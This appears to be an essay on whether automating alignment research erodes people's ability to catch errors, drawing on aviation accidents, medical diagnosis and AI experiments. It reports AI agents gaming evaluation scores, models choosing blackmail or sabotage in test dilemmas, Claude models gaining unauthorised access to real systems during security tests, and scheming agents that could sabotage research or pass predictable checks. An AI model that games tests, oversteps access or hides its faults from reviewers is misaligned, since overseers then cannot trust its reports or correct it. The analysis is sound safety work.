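The hit rate is the share of flawed items that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches half the errors and flags 5% of the sound work therefore has a d′ of 1.645. The formula uses both rates because someone who flagged everything would catch every error. Someone who flags items at random has equal rates and a d′ of zero.

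The model combines different sources of evidence by adding their squared d′ values. This reviewer's d′ of 1.645 squares to 2.71, of which 0.25 is what a person without special training could achieve and 2.46 comes from expertise. A moderately good checker adds 6.25. The total of 8.96 gives a d′ of 2.99 and a hit rate of 91.1%.

Skill adds less when the checker is working. By the same formula, one more unit of expertise would raise this reviewer's hit rate from 50% to about 61% without the checker, but only from 91.1% to about 93.5% with it. With the best checker that Gan and Gan consider, the gain would be about a tenth of a percentage point. Keeping people in practice costs money because they work more slowly by hand, so an organisation with a better checker pays for less practice. Complacency doesn't explain this result, because the managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear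 the full cost of every missed error.

The table gives the results of Gan and Gan's simulation, in which the checker fails after working well for a long time. They chose the inputs for illustration and did not measure real reviewers.

| Simulated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
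| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over the long run, the organization with the best checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst checker. But during interruptions it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%, and most of that difference comes early, before its staff have rebuilt their skills. If it accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% in an emergency, it would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the interruption instead of 21.5%. Gan and Gan also point out that some tools make expert interpretation more useful, in which case the result may not hold.

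Training that starts after the failure comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose that staff lose 10% of their verification capacity each period, that new training takes four periods to have any effect, and that the organisation needs a capacity of 1 throughout. If it starts with 1, its capacity falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods. To have 1 left for the fourth decision, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, if a share q survives each period and help takes L periods to arrive, the organisation must start with the capacity it needs divided by q^(L − 1). Training already under way when the checker fails would reduce this requirement. The figures are hypothetical, but the reasoning would apply to any team that relies on a promise to retrain.

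It depends, however, on two assumptions that Gan and Gan state. The organisation must have specified the error it wants to catch, and it must recognise that it has lost its checker. Both assumptions are reasonable for a failed airspeed instrument. Even without the usual warnings, Casner's pilots noticed nearly every instrument fault, probably because the instruments showed conflicting readings.

Gan and Gan suggest planting known mistakes in AI-written research, such as a wrong sign, an unsuitable statistical test or test data that has leaked into the training data, and seeing whether reviewers find them. This would measure how well reviewers detect those kinds of mistake, but not "errors no one thought to seed". *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal,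 and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and few people would think to plant it.

The second assumption is harder to meet. A checker may keep producing results after the work has moved on to cases it was not designed for. Nobody then knows when to start counting the four periods, and the people who must later work without the checker face unfamiliar cases. Gan and Gan propose repeated tests on fresh examples to expose these silent failures, but their reserve calculation applies only after someone has noticed the failure.

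### An autothrottle and an honesty test

An autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold the speed the pilots have chosen. Suppose it stops doing so during an approach. An attentive pilot sees the speed falling within seconds, while a less attentive one may notice only when a warning sounds a minute later. Either way, the pilot pushes the thrust levers forward by hand, and once the aircraft is back at its proper speed, the fault has no further effect on the flight.

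Suppose that research agents at an AI company build a test of honesty. The test puts a model in situations where lying would make it look good, and a second model marks the answers. The second model wrongly counts any answer that admits some uncertainty as honest. A model can therefore lie about a failed program by writing "I may be mistaken, but everything seems to work" and still get full marks. In March the test looks sound. It separates ordinary models from models that researchers trained to lie, but only because those models never hedge.

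In April another team uses the test to choose between training methods and picks the one that teaches models to hedge. In June a third team uses the resulting model as its example of an honest model when calibrating a probe, a tool for finding signs of lying in a model's internal activity. By August three papers appear to support one another, but all depend on the same mistake. In September someone reading the transcripts for another purpose notices a hedged lie that the test gave a perfect score.

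No program crashed and no alarm sounded. The agents may have done everything they were asked to do, so switching them off in September would not fix anything. The job is closer to an accident investigation than to a takeover, because someone has to find out which conclusions depended on the test, redo that work and decide what to do about the model trained in April, which people may already be using.

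An investigation has the great advantage of time. Bainbridge doubted that people could act well in a hurry, not that they could solve problems. If someone had noticed the flaw in March, a researcher could have fixed it in an afternoon without special speed or dexterity. The repair is bigger in September because other work now depends on the test. Real research groups also replicate results and read transcripts, which might have exposed the flaw sooner, but they do so when somebody decides to, whereas a low-speed warning sounds whether or not the crew thought of checking.

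### Resuming the work by hand

A pilot who disconnects the autopilot can fly the aircraft by hand, but nobody could take over the work of the agents at Anthropic in the same way. Those agents made a billion or more decisions in August 2026. A person looking at one decision per second, without sleep, would need more than 31 years to see them all. Researchers who stop trusting their agents therefore cannot continue at the same pace themselves. They can do a small part of the work, ask other agents to repeat it, or stop. The other agents may have the same weaknesses as the first.

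The human role may also move so far from hands-on research that people could no longer take the work back. In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, agents run experiments and monitor other models, while people set the targets and put the evidence together. Later, agents propose new lines of research and assemble more of the evidence, while people judge the results and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. A funding body can reject a report or end a grant, but its members do not finish the experiments themselves.

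Researchers can usually pause an experiment without harm, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. Louw describes a similar option for cars, which could use a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to reach a safe position on the road if the driver is not ready to take over. Gan and Gan note that an organisation that can safely postpone a decision, or get independent experts in time, may need little or no human reserve. A laboratory that is willing to wait could therefore be safer without a human takeover than an airline whose pilots can take over.

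A developer may not be willing to pause, though. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research partly because human researchers are too slow and scarce to keep up if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems. The same pressure would discourage a long pause. Carlsmith hopes developers will restrain themselves but worries that large amounts of restraint will be hard to achieve.

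The essay also uses the word "hand-off" for a change after which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Some writers on cars use the word in nearly the opposite sense, as a synonym for takeover. Carlsmith stresses that AI systems could match the best human researchers without a hand-off, since people could still evaluate the work as it appears and intervene only when they identify a problem.

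That arrangement keeps people involved without making them a bottleneck, but it depends on the skill that automation may be eroding. In a cockpit, an alarm can alert a pilot who has stopped paying attention. Under Carlsmith's arrangement, people must notice problems themselves before they can intervene. If they approve everything because they can no longer tell good work from bad, a hand-off has in effect taken place without anyone deciding on it or being able to say when it happened.

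### Accidents without a clean takeover

Real pilots are not always as attentive as the one in the invented example. In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on the autothrottle to control their speed as they approached San Francisco, and did not realise that they had set up the automation wrongly. There was no dramatic sign of the mistake, and they left the monitoring of their speed to the automation until the aircraft was too slow to stay in the air. Ong and colleagues use the crash to show that this problem persists even in a mature safety system.

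On Air France Flight 447, the handover itself was clear. Over the Atlantic in 2009, ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected with a warning, and the pilots had control. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

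A pilot can know how to take over and still not recognise when to do it. In an earlier accident, near Cali in Colombia in 1995, the crew took over slowly and incompletely. According to Endsley's lecture, they entered "R" in the flight computer for a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer's database used R for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from Cali. More than a minute passed before the crew noticed. They then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened, and turned back towards their course while still descending, apparently unaware of how close the mountains were. Endsley called this "automation fixation", the urge to keep trying to make the system work, and asked when a crew should give up and fly manually.

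At sea, the delay can be much longer. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket, more than a day after the cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose. The crew had not noticed that the ship was no longer receiving its true position. *On Your Watch*, a paper on the accident, argues that automation delays both the consequences of errors and the chance to detect them. The flawed honesty test causes the same kind of delay, but its consequences may take months to appear.

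Colonoscopy software involves no takeover, since the doctor controls the camera throughout. If the doctor and the software both miss an adenoma, the examination ends normally. The doctor may learn of the mistake years later, if the patient develops cancer, or never. Yet the contested Polish evidence of deskilling comes from this setting. People could therefore lose their ability to catch errors in research even if nobody takes over from an agent.

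Research agents can also choose and run their own experiments, while colonoscopy software only puts a box around a polyp. A 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, which Louw cites, found that people were much more vulnerable to automation failures when the machine chose and carried out actions as well as gathering and analysing information. Louw cautions that the studies it covered dealt with tasks such as traffic control and routing drones, so the result may not apply even to cars. If it does apply to research, an agent that chooses and runs its own experiments poses a greater risk than colonoscopy software.

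The objection therefore defeats the simple claim that cockpits have clear takeovers and research has none. But a mistake in research can still take longer to show. The aircraft and the ship hit something within minutes or about a day, and investigators could then trace the mistake. A false belief about how to measure honesty may have no visible effect until someone relies on it in deciding to use a dangerous model.

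### The decisions that come closest

Research does have moments at which a person has to say yes or no, most often when approving a result. In the invented example, the April team could have stopped the error from spreading by reading a few dozen transcripts before adopting the test. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that these approvals are so frequent that people may stop looking. Starting a training run is a rarer and more expensive decision. A person can interrupt the run, but a flawed test that helped shape the training will affect the finished model even if every computer works perfectly.

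Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the decision to release a model. They imagine a series of AI systems, each more capable than the last. Before each release, people and agents combine all the evidence into an overall assessment of how likely the new system is to be safe. If the assessment is too optimistic, the company may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. A release inside the company can matter as much as a public one, because the new system then joins the agents that assess its successor, even if it should have failed its own assessment.

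These decisions differ from a takeover in what prompts them. An autopilot disconnects because something has gone wrong or the system has reached a limit, whereas a release decision comes up because the model is finished. All the results may look good, and the people deciding have no particular reason to think their judgement will be needed this time.

But they do know the decision is coming. In Gan and Gan's example, the organisation needs a reserve of 1.372 because its checker can fail without notice. A laboratory that knows four periods ahead when it must decide could start training its reviewers now, so they are ready on the day without the extra reserve. It could also give them weeks to reach a decision, which no pilot on an approach has. This preparation would work best for errors the laboratory can already describe. The reviewers would still have to judge months of work they had not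 followed closely, which puts them in much the same position as the people in Endsley and Kiris's experiment who were slowest to decide.

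## Alignment research often lacks a right answer to check against

A pathologist can check under a microscope whether a growth was an adenoma, and a flight recorder stores how far an aircraft drifted from its assigned altitude. Premise 3 is that alignment researchers also have this kind of ground truth.

Developers have no right answer to check against for the question they care about most, which is whether a very capable model would behave well if it had a real chance to do serious harm, for example if it controlled a company's servers and nobody was watching. They could observe the answer only by giving the model that chance. They can stage a harmless imitation, but the model may behave well in it because it recognises the imitation, or because the imitation leaves out whatever would have led it to misbehave. Researchers therefore study a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property they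 care about, such as the score on an honesty test. They then have to judge how much they can infer about that property from the proxy.

### How people learn to judge well

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's judgement deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition is impressively good. To their surprise, they mostly agreed. They described intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation reminds an expert of a pattern in memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. People can learn such patterns only if the same signs go with the same outcomes regularly enough, and if they have long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

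Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers went through specific cases with them and found a range of signs the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. By contrast, in a long-running study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think no amount of practice would have helped, because large historical events are too irregular to learn from.

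A person can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. The same is probably true of alignment researchers. Someone who has trained a hundred small models found out within hours each time whether the training worked, so they have had many chances to get good at predicting it, but they have had almost no chance to learn whether a model that passed its safety tests would have behaved well with real power. Their success at predicting training results may still make them confident in their predictions about safety. Kahneman and Klein warn that people cannot tell by how an intuition feels whether it rests on skill, so a researcher's confidence is poor evidence that they are right.

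Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Researchers who relied on the flawed honesty test in the earlier example would be similarly misled. Their method would teach models to lie politely, but every model they trained to hedge would score well, so they would grow more confident in the method.

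Human judgement is unreliable here, and a statistical rule might do better, but people need a measurable outcome and a collection of similar past cases to build one. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared such rules with the judgements of professionals, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63 studies and worse in 8. Nobody has a collection of superhuman models labelled "safe" and "dangerous". This lack of labelled cases keeps people from learning to tell the two apart and also makes it hard to train a machine to do it.

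Researchers who never got fast, clear feedback on a judgement may have little skill to lose to automation. For them, the risk is handing the judgement to AI without knowing how good they or the AI are at it.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment research includes both crisp and fuzzy tasks, a distinction Leike introduced in 2024 on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. As Bowkis and colleagues define the terms, a crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree, for instance about what a research paper implies. Most tasks lie somewhere between these extremes.

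A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is hard to write down exactly what makes the answer correct. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, not just inconsistent. A laboratory can reduce the effect of random mistakes by averaging the judgements of more reviewers, but this won't help if they all err in the same direction.

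Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a metric improved. In normal science, in which Carlsmith includes mathematics, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes, or whether a proof is correct. Neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle conceptual research, so people must judge it mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where humanity's record of reaching agreement is much weaker than in normal science. An argument that good behaviour in today's models will carry over to far more capable ones is at least partly conceptual.

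Carlsmith considers much alignment research to be normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it, since people have a good record of judging normal science. AI systems could then do a huge amount of experimental work on ways to evaluate the conceptual part of alignment research, such as testing whether a method for catching flawed arguments works.

Bowkis and colleagues give a different, less comforting explanation for the good record of science. Individual scientists have often judged badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because people kept testing and revising, and nobody came to harm in the meantime. This correction has worked less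 well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, it may come only after a dangerous model has been released.

The two positions are fairly close, because each is strongest on different questions. Carlsmith's optimism suits questions where a wrong answer does little harm, which include most of what researchers test on current models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in these models is often easy to catch. Their argument concerns the step from these results to a more capable model. The record of normal science is less reassuring there, because scientists built it in conditions where they could safely be wrong.

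Crisp and fuzzy work are also hard to separate, as Zhang argued about routine and judgement in social science. An agent that looks for ways to make a model misbehave has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each situation and how to interpret an ambiguous response, even though its task seems crisp because it either finds some or doesn't. If it finds none, these small decisions affect whether that result means anything. Capabilities research has less of this trouble because developers can train a model, run a benchmark that measures roughly what they want, adjust the training and repeat.

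### Ten passed tests and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the overall safety assessment before a release can go badly wrong even if every individual study is sound. They imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten assume the same false theory of how models behave, they can all mislead in the same direction.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the developers initially think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. They run ten tests, each of which a safe model passes with probability 0.9 and an unsafe model with probability 0.3. Each pass triples the odds that the model is safe. If the tests are independent, ten passes multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, leaving about a 0.002% chance that the model is unsafe.

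Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten tests is false, in which case any model passes all of them. The probability of ten passes becomes

- for a safe model: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.414
- for an unsafe model: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.100

The risk that the model is unsafe is 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.414), or about 19%. That is roughly ten thousand times the first figure, though both come from the same ten results.

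| Tests passed, with no failures | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk if a shared assumption may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 19% |
| 20 | less than one in a billion | 32% |

In the last column, the risk rises again after about four tests. A safe model should occasionally fail a working test and would pass ten in a row only about 35% of the time, so a long perfect record is evidence that the tests don't work. After ten passes, the chance that the shared assumption is false rises from 10% to about 39%. If safe models never failed a working test, the risk would not rise again, but no number of passes would bring it below 9%.

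An eleventh pass on the same kind of test would raise the risk to about 21%, while one on an equally accurate test that doesn't depend on the assumption would lower it to about 7.5%. A laboratory whose agents can produce a hundred similar studies in a week may therefore gain less from them than from one study that works differently.

People are not naturally good at allowing for dependencies between pieces of evidence. Kahneman and Klein note that people tend to be more confident when the evidence is consistent, so evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" makes them too sure. Bowkis and colleagues add that the dependencies can be hard to see. Two papers that use the same technique to look inside a model are obviously linked, but it is less obvious what follows if one model wrote both papers or if reviewers share a blind spot. Safety engineers have proposed mapping dependencies with diagrams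 called Bayesian belief networks, which may help, but only with dependencies that somebody has thought of. A laboratory could also rely on a few key papers chosen by an agent, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

Redundant instruments on an aircraft can also fail together, as when ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France Flight 447. But that crew got a warning, whereas ten safety tests that rest on the same false assumption all pass, and nothing reveals the error.

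### An alignment problem with a score

Researchers can sometimes turn part of alignment into a well-defined task, and agents then do very well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work out how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, a small and a larger language model had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

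The measure is called performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's score when trained on the correct answers − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% right, and the strong model would get 80% right if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model instead learns only from the weak teacher and gets 75% right, its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

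Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. They chose their own ideas, ran their own experiments and shared results on a forum. They did best when each had a different, loosely described starting direction, and worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

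Part of the score probably came from fitting the test. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and saw their score each time, so Wen and colleagues concede that the test data had in effect become tuning data. Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports how the two best methods performed on mathematics and coding without being redesigned. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse.

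The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it was a method that had scored 0.78, so it is unknown whether the best one would have worked at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly, though they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the data and models the agents used to develop them.

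Some of the agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others found correct labels by changing a single answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. They caught and disqualified the offending entries, helped by knowing exactly what the agents were supposed to do and which information was off limits.

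This was progress on a real research problem, but the score existed only because the researchers had the correct answers and hid them. If people ever have to train a model on questions they cannot answer themselves, nobody will be able to compute a PGR. Someone will have to make a fuzzy judgement about whether a method that worked with two small language models will also work with people as the weak teacher. Anthropic acknowledges that "most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat as this one". Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which would leave people with the part of the work with the least ground truth.

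### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

A broader experiment followed in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), leaking private information and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one chip.

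Each method's score was based on how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it didn't improve every benchmark. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary.

For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They averaged two and a half years in technical AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance on average over several runs, while ideas from six researchers closed an average of 20%.

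These figures don't show that the agents had better ideas. The researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some human ideas scored zero because they damaged the model's general abilities, which a trial run might have revealed in time to fix. Chen and colleagues also do not treat the figures as a direct comparison. A fairer hint comes from 30 further runs in which agents began with a human idea and could then change or abandon it. These runs did about as well as 30 in which agents chose their own direction, so human guidance at the start did not seem to help on these problems.

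To check whether the improvements were real, Chen and colleagues kept back a benchmark for each failure that the agents never saw. The top method beat the original model on it in all ten cases. The gains also held when they applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. They then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations to draw out bad behaviour and an AI judge grades the response. The newly trained models did better on almost every failure and conversation length. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise. This fits the worked example above, in which one test of a different kind was worth more than many similar ones.

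The evidence that the methods did no other damage is weaker. According to Anthropic's summary, the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. Chen and colleagues checked general knowledge, arithmetic problems and the ability to follow instructions. The instruction-following score fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be due to chance, but chance does not easily explain a drop in all ten cases.

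In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the distance to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so the score could no longer serve as an independent check. Using one model to align its successor also raises other problems.

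Both experiments concern problems that someone could score, and success on these may overstate what agents can do elsewhere. *Benchmarking real work*, a LessWrong post, argues that benchmarks share this bias. People build them from tasks that are easy to grade, and such tasks also make good training material, so models become especially good at them. The post has only anecdotal evidence that models do worse when people grade the work by hand. Chen and colleagues recognise the same limit in their own work. If a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for it, agents have no score to improve.

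### A better score without a better model

At Anthropic, a safety score has already improved much more than the behaviour it was supposed to measure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tendency of the company's earlier models to sometimes take drastic action in fictional dilemmas. The tests gave a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging a competitor's research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time.

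The obvious remedy, training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, reduced the rate only to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations, so anyone looking only at the original test would have wrongly concluded that the problem was almost solved.

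Another set of training data produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the broader audit. In this data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI itself is never tempted, so the examples look quite different from the test. Kutasov and colleagues think this data worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour along with the behaviour.

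Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test is an easy mistake to make, and Anthropic partly made it with a released product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training also makes misbehaviour harder to detect, because the test stops revealing it while much of the problem remains.

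The researchers discovered this because they had a second measure that they had not trained on. In that respect it worked like a pathology report, and it is a good argument for keeping some tests separate from training. But the audit is also a proxy. It covers a finite set of situations that people or AI systems thought of, and Kutasov and colleagues say it cannot rule out circumstances in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. An airline that trained its pilots only for the examiner's favourite exercises would learn of its mistake from ordinary flights, but developers have no similarly safe way to learn how a model behaves in the most dangerous circumstances.

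### Doctors disagree about the right answer too

This account may give medicine too much credit, because pathologists often disagree. In *Progress in Medicine* (2015), an end-of-year editorial in PLOS Medicine, the pathologist Andrew Beck singled out a study of breast biopsies by Joann Elmore and colleagues. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists read the same material again after six months. They repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer and 53% for atypia.

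Colonoscopy has the same difficulty. Sessile serrated lesions are growths that can turn into cancer but look much like harmless hyperplastic polyps. According to *Histopathological Spectrum and Yield of Advanced Neoplasia in Opportunistic Colonoscopy*, they made up 3.0% of polyp removals in one group of patients and 51.4% of lesions in another screening programme, an implausibly large difference. In *Histologic Reappraisal and Evaluation of MLH1 Protein Expression in Sessile Serrated Lesions*, two examiners re-examined 287 polyps originally recorded as hyperplastic. Both found a serrated lesion in 18 cases, and they disagreed about 26 more. A third examiner agreed with one of them on 12 of these and with the other on 8, and called four hyperplastic polyps and two adenomas. A hospital would therefore struggle to prove that its endoscopists were getting worse at finding serrated lesions.

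A laboratory report is also a judgement, as the objection says. But doctors disagree most about borderline cases, and adenomas, which the Polish study counted, are clearer. *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* measured agreement among three experts who judged polyps by their appearance during colonoscopy. It used kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.52 for all polyps, 0.66 for adenomas, and 0.89 for adenomas when the experts were highly confident.

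Doctors can also often improve their ground truth by taking another kind of measurement. In *Inter‐observer agreement for the histological diagnosis of invasive lobular breast carcinoma*, 35 pathologists classified breast cancers, first from ordinary slides and then with an added stain for the protein E-cadherin. The median kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.58 to 0.75, and their agreement with the reference diagnosis rose from 0.67 to 0.86.

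When no extra measurement can settle a question, later evidence may. In *Low reproducibility of equivocal categories of the Bethesda System*, five pathologists read cell samples from thyroid nodules and all agreed in only 14.6% of cases, but the researchers knew which nodules were cancerous and could compare each reading with the truth. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* used ten breast biopsies on which local reviewers had disagreed. In every case, doctors later removed more tissue and found no cancer, and the patient's next annual mammogram was normal.

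Alignment researchers have rough counterparts to these methods. They can look for signs of lying inside a model as well as in its answers. They can deliberately train a hidden flaw into a model and see whether a test finds it, since they already know the flaw is there. They also learn from the misbehaviour of models already in use. But in the most serious cases, they cannot safely wait for the outcome. A missed cancer can kill a patient, but doctors can still learn from the mistake, whereas a developer that waits to see whether a highly capable model is dangerous may not get that opportunity.

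How badly premise 3 fails therefore depends on the task. A laboratory could count how many planted bugs its staff find, or how often they correctly predict a benchmark result, and repeat the count a year later, much as the Polish team counted adenomas. It could try the same with judgements about whether an experiment supports its conclusion, although people would argue more over the marking. It has no such count for the judgement that a new, more capable model is safe. A reviewer whose judgement has declined, one whose judgement was never good and one who is always right could all approve the same models, and perhaps only a disaster would reveal the difference.

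## The machine doing the research may be the thing under study

Premise 4 is that the machine people rely on is separate from whatever they are judging. This holds for crash investigators, who read flight data from a recorder that had no part in flying the aircraft. AI companies, however, often use a model to study itself or its close relatives, as when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. A fault in such a model can affect both the behaviour that researchers want to examine and the examination itself.

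### What a second check is worth

The damage depends on the kind of fault. Suppose, for example, that 100 of a laboratory's safety studies contain a serious mistake and an AI reviewer catches the mistake in 80 of them.

Some faults have nothing to do with the model under study. For example, a research agent might drop the last row of every data file because of a software bug. If the laboratory adds a second, equally good reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, the second reviewer catches 16 of the 20 mistakes the first one missed and leaves 4. Most studies of pilots concern faults like this. Casner's pilots, for example, could have checked the faulty altimeter against working ones. Research on automation bias also mostly concerns why people skip a check that would have worked, so it offers less help when people make the check and the check fails too.

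A check can fail because the tool doing it shares the faults of the system it examines. Suppose the agent, the reviewer and the model under study all come from similar training and all treat a hedged lie as an honest answer. If 15 of 100 mistakes come from this blind spot, the reviewer misses all 15, and so does every additional copy of it. Models may also favour their own output. Panickssery and others found in 2024 that language models acting as judges could recognise text they had written and tended to score it higher.

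Training a tool on its reviewer's approval causes a different problem. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train agents on human approval, the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose the agents in the example train for a long time on the reviewer's verdicts. Of the 80 mistakes the reviewer used to catch, the agents stop making 40 and learn to present the other 40 in a way it accepts. The laboratory now has 60 flawed studies instead of 100, but all 60 pass review, up from 20. A second copy of the reviewer would also pass all 60. A reviewer that works differently and still catches 80% of them would miss 12.

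A scheming agent might deliberately sabotage research that would expose its hidden goal or a similar goal in its successor. A bug that drops rows from a data file does so whether or not anyone plans to look, but a scheming agent that can predict a second check can behave well until the check is over. Passing that check is then no evidence that the agent is trustworthy. A check the agent does not expect may still work.

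### What Claude wrote about its own behaviour

Anthropic had to investigate its own models in the summer of 2026. Axios reported in July (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that it was not.

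Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September because it now thought the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

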